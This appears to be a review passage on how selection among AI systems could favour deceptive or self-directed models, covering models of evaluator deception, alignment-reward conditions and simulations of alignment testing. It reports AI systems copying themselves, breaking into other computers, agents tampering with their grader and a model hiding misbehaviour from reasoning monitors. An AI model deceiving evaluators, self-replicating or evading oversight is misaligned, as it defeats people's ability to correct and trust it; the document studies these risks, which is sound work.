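Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), two biologists and an AI researcher, side with Hendrycks. *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* considers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates the first with domestication and the second with going feral. He notes that their examples of breeding include methods already in use, in which engineers repeatedly vary a model or its instructions and keep whatever scores best on a benchmark.

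The two sides therefore agree about the categories, but not about how safe breeding is or how close the ecosystem scenario may be. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can fail because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and behavioural tests easily miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, ten thousand tests would have a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, but a hundred million uses would lead to about a hundred catastrophes. Dog breeders face the same problem, but the damage one dog can do is limited.

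Müller and colleagues suggest that the ecosystem scenario may be near, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. In one, Xudong Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could copy themselves. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. For evolution to follow, the copies would also have to differ in ways they passed on, and keep reproducing for many generations on computers that nobody shut down. Boudry thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close we are to that.

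If such evolution began, it might be fast. In a statement from Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels points out that AI systems could inherit what earlier systems had learned and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. He and his co-authors want reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) object that regulators would first need a reproducible way to decide when a system is evolvable enough to require such controls.

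Müller and colleagues defend early action with the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also argue that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. The principle they quote doesn't require that, because a measure that is extremely expensive or does little to reduce the risk is not cost-effective. It does support cheap precautions, such as testing whether new models can copy themselves.

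### When AI systems design their successors

An intermediate case is one in which AI systems design the next generation while people still decide which designs to run. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this case under four main assumptions:

- Each program has fixed probabilities of designing particular successors, and people cannot change them.
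- People decide how much computing power each program's successors receive, and that amount is the program's fitness.
- No design ever recurs, so the population moves outwards along a branching tree of possible programs.
- Programs do not communicate or adapt their designs to what people and other programs do.

If yₘ is the amount of program *m* in the population, fₘ its fitness and Qₙₘ the probability that it designs program *n*, the amount of program *n* in the next generation is

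yₙ′ = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ

where the sum runs over all programs *m*. Biologists use the same equation for selection with mutation. Fisher's theorem guarantees rising average fitness in this equation only if there is no mutation, whereas a self-designed successor may be nothing like its parent. Harris's simplest counterexample is a program with one possible successor, which also has only one, and so on, each less fit than the last. Human control of resources doesn't help, because people have nothing better to choose.

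A program's long-run success depends on its ability to produce good designers. Suppose program A has fitness 2 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. After one generation, A's line is twice as large as B's. After three generations B's line is ahead, and after ten it is about 19 times as large as A's. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a line its lineage exponent, which here is 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

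Fitness does rise to the highest level the population can reach if it has an upper limit and a condition called η-locking holds. Under η-locking, every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies of itself. Suppose people run 100 copies of a program with fitness 2, which leave 200 successors, and 180 of these are useless. If the other 20 are locked copies, the next generation consists of 40 good programs. If they are ordinary copies that design as badly as the original, the next generation has 4 good programs and 36 useless ones, and average fitness stays at 0.2. Developers could achieve something similar to locking by keeping old models in service until a new model has proved itself.

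But high fitness is good for people only if it reflects what they need. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of two independently inherited parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. With locking and limited fitness, both parts rise to their maximum. Suppose capability contributes up to 10 and deception up to 3. A line of fully capable, honest programs has fitness 10, and an equally capable line that also deceives has fitness 13. If both lines keep those values, the ratio of deceptive to honest programs grows by a factor of 1.3 per generation, or about 14 over ten generations.

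This follows almost directly from the assumptions that deception brings an advantage and doesn't reduce capability. If evaluators caught enough deception to make its average contribution negative, selection would act against it. Harris recommends basing reproduction on objective measures, such as performance on a computing task, because programs then can't gain by fooling a human judge. He accepts that programs could still find loopholes in the measure. Ofria's self-copying programs did this when they evolved to recognise an automatic test, so removing the human judge would remove only one kind of deception.

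### When does it pay to help people?

In Harris's model people set fitness directly. Lo and Zhao, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ask what happens when AI systems can pay for some of their own reproduction and people can only help some of them more than others. Their unit is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a model, and a lineage is a group of instances with the same inherited policy. An aligned instance gives up part of its resources to provide a service to people. A self-directed one spends everything on making more instances. The result depends on four quantities:

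- *c* is the share of its resources that an aligned instance gives up.
- *B* is the reward people can give an instance, as a fraction of what it normally earns.
- *s* is the probability that people reward an aligned instance. They mistakenly reward a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*.
- *r* is the difference between those two probabilities, 2*s* − 1.

If a self-directed instance without a reward leaves 1 unit of offspring, an aligned instance leaves 1 − c + sB on average and a self-directed one leaves 1 + (1 − s)B. The aligned instance does at least as well if

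*rB* ≥ *c*

provided that *s* is more than one half. Lo and Zhao prove that selection then favours lineages whose instances are all aligned. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy in place of relatedness.

Rewards must reach aligned instances more often than others, but they don't have to reach only aligned instances. Suppose helping uses 10 per cent of an instance's resources. If people always judge correctly, a reward of 10 per cent is enough. If they are right 90 per cent of the time, they need to offer 12.5 per cent, and if they are right 60 per cent of the time, 50 per cent. If they are right only half the time, no reward is large enough. For the same reason, it isn't enough for AI to make people richer if they spend the extra money on all AI systems alike. Self-directed lineages then gain as much as helpful ones without using resources to help.

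Some instances may keep helping people even when help goes unrewarded in normal times, because it can act as insurance. Instances that share parameters or data centres can all fail together, and people may then restore the ones that helped them. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a simpler example to show why a lineage can do best by dividing its instances between two policies. Suppose the environment rewards finishing a task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 per cent, and only instances that chose the rewarded action reproduce. A lineage that always puts the task first dies out the first time good conduct is rewarded. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run puts the task first in 80 per cent of its instances, even though each instance is then rewarded only 68 per cent of the time.

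In Lo and Zhao's model, let *p* be the probability of a shared failure in each generation and *h* the lineage's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. Without other rewards, the best share of aligned instances is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/*r*

or zero if that is negative. If failures happen in 2 per cent of generations and helping costs 10 per cent, the formula gives these shares:

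| How often people judge correctly | No self-repair | Self-repair at 10% of human capacity | Self-repair at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Insurance is therefore a weak incentive, and it disappears long before AI systems can repair themselves as well as people can. It also disappears if the AI population grows so large that people can restore only a small fraction of it. Lo and Zhao find that even where selection still favours some help, that help may not be enough for the human population to survive.

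People may also stop checking AI behaviour, because checking takes effort and, if everyone benefits equally from the resulting good behaviour, those who leave it to others do better. Lo and Zhao treat this as natural selection among humans. This is the least convincing part of the model, because people can fund inspectors through taxes, which doesn't depend on careful inspectors having more children. Their assumption that helping has a cost, *c*, also fits some services poorly. A chatbot that gives good advice earns money by doing so, and *c* may then be zero. The model applies best to benefits that nobody pays for, such as the refusal of a profitable but harmful request.

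### Selection by alignment tests

Developers already use tests to help decide which models to release. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates what repeated selection of this kind might do. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, one for how good it makes the model look in a test and one for how much good it does in the world. A deceptive belief makes the model look good but does harm. Models with higher test scores leave more copies.

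When the two numbers were unrelated, about a quarter of the available beliefs were deceptive, and selection raised their share in the final population to 35 per cent. When the numbers matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained in the final population. Eicher then let copies randomly replace some beliefs with new ones. Under the strongest selection in that experiment, this mutation raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the models did slightly more harm than under weak selection.

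Eicher also tried several remedies. Evaluators who gradually improved at recognising real value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell. Changing only the questions, to target common deceptive beliefs, lowered the models' real value. Together, improving evaluators, changing questions and mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised real value, while test scores stayed about the same. Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough. That may be right, but he did not test the measures in pairs, so one of the three may be unnecessary.

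### From models to deployed systems

Harris, Lo and Zhao studied equations, and Eicher represented beliefs as pairs of numbers. None of them measured how much deception helps a real model spread, or how accurately people reward helpful models. Their results show what selection would do under stated conditions, which are largely untested.

Some striking recent behaviour of real AI systems has possible explanations other than natural selection. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents separate cybersecurity tasks as part of an evaluation. The agents turned a shared software registry into a message board, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. An independent investigation found that much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the program that graded them. Brennan and colleagues caution that the findings do not establish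 how the agents acquired this behaviour. Ordinary training that rewards high scores could produce it without competition between lineages.

Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which training penalised a model for misbehaviour visible in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping. Lo and Zhao predict a similar effect across lineages, in which moderate penalties favour real compliance and very harsh ones favour evasion. The experiment trained a single model, so it supports the general idea but does not test the prediction about populations.

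To show that selection among AI systems had produced a trait, researchers would need to follow a family of models over several generations and find that the trait became more common because versions with it left more descendants. The best place to look is among models with public parameters, since anyone can download, alter and share them and the original developer cannot recall them. People still do all the copying, so selection favours whatever the people who download these models want. Some users want a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests.
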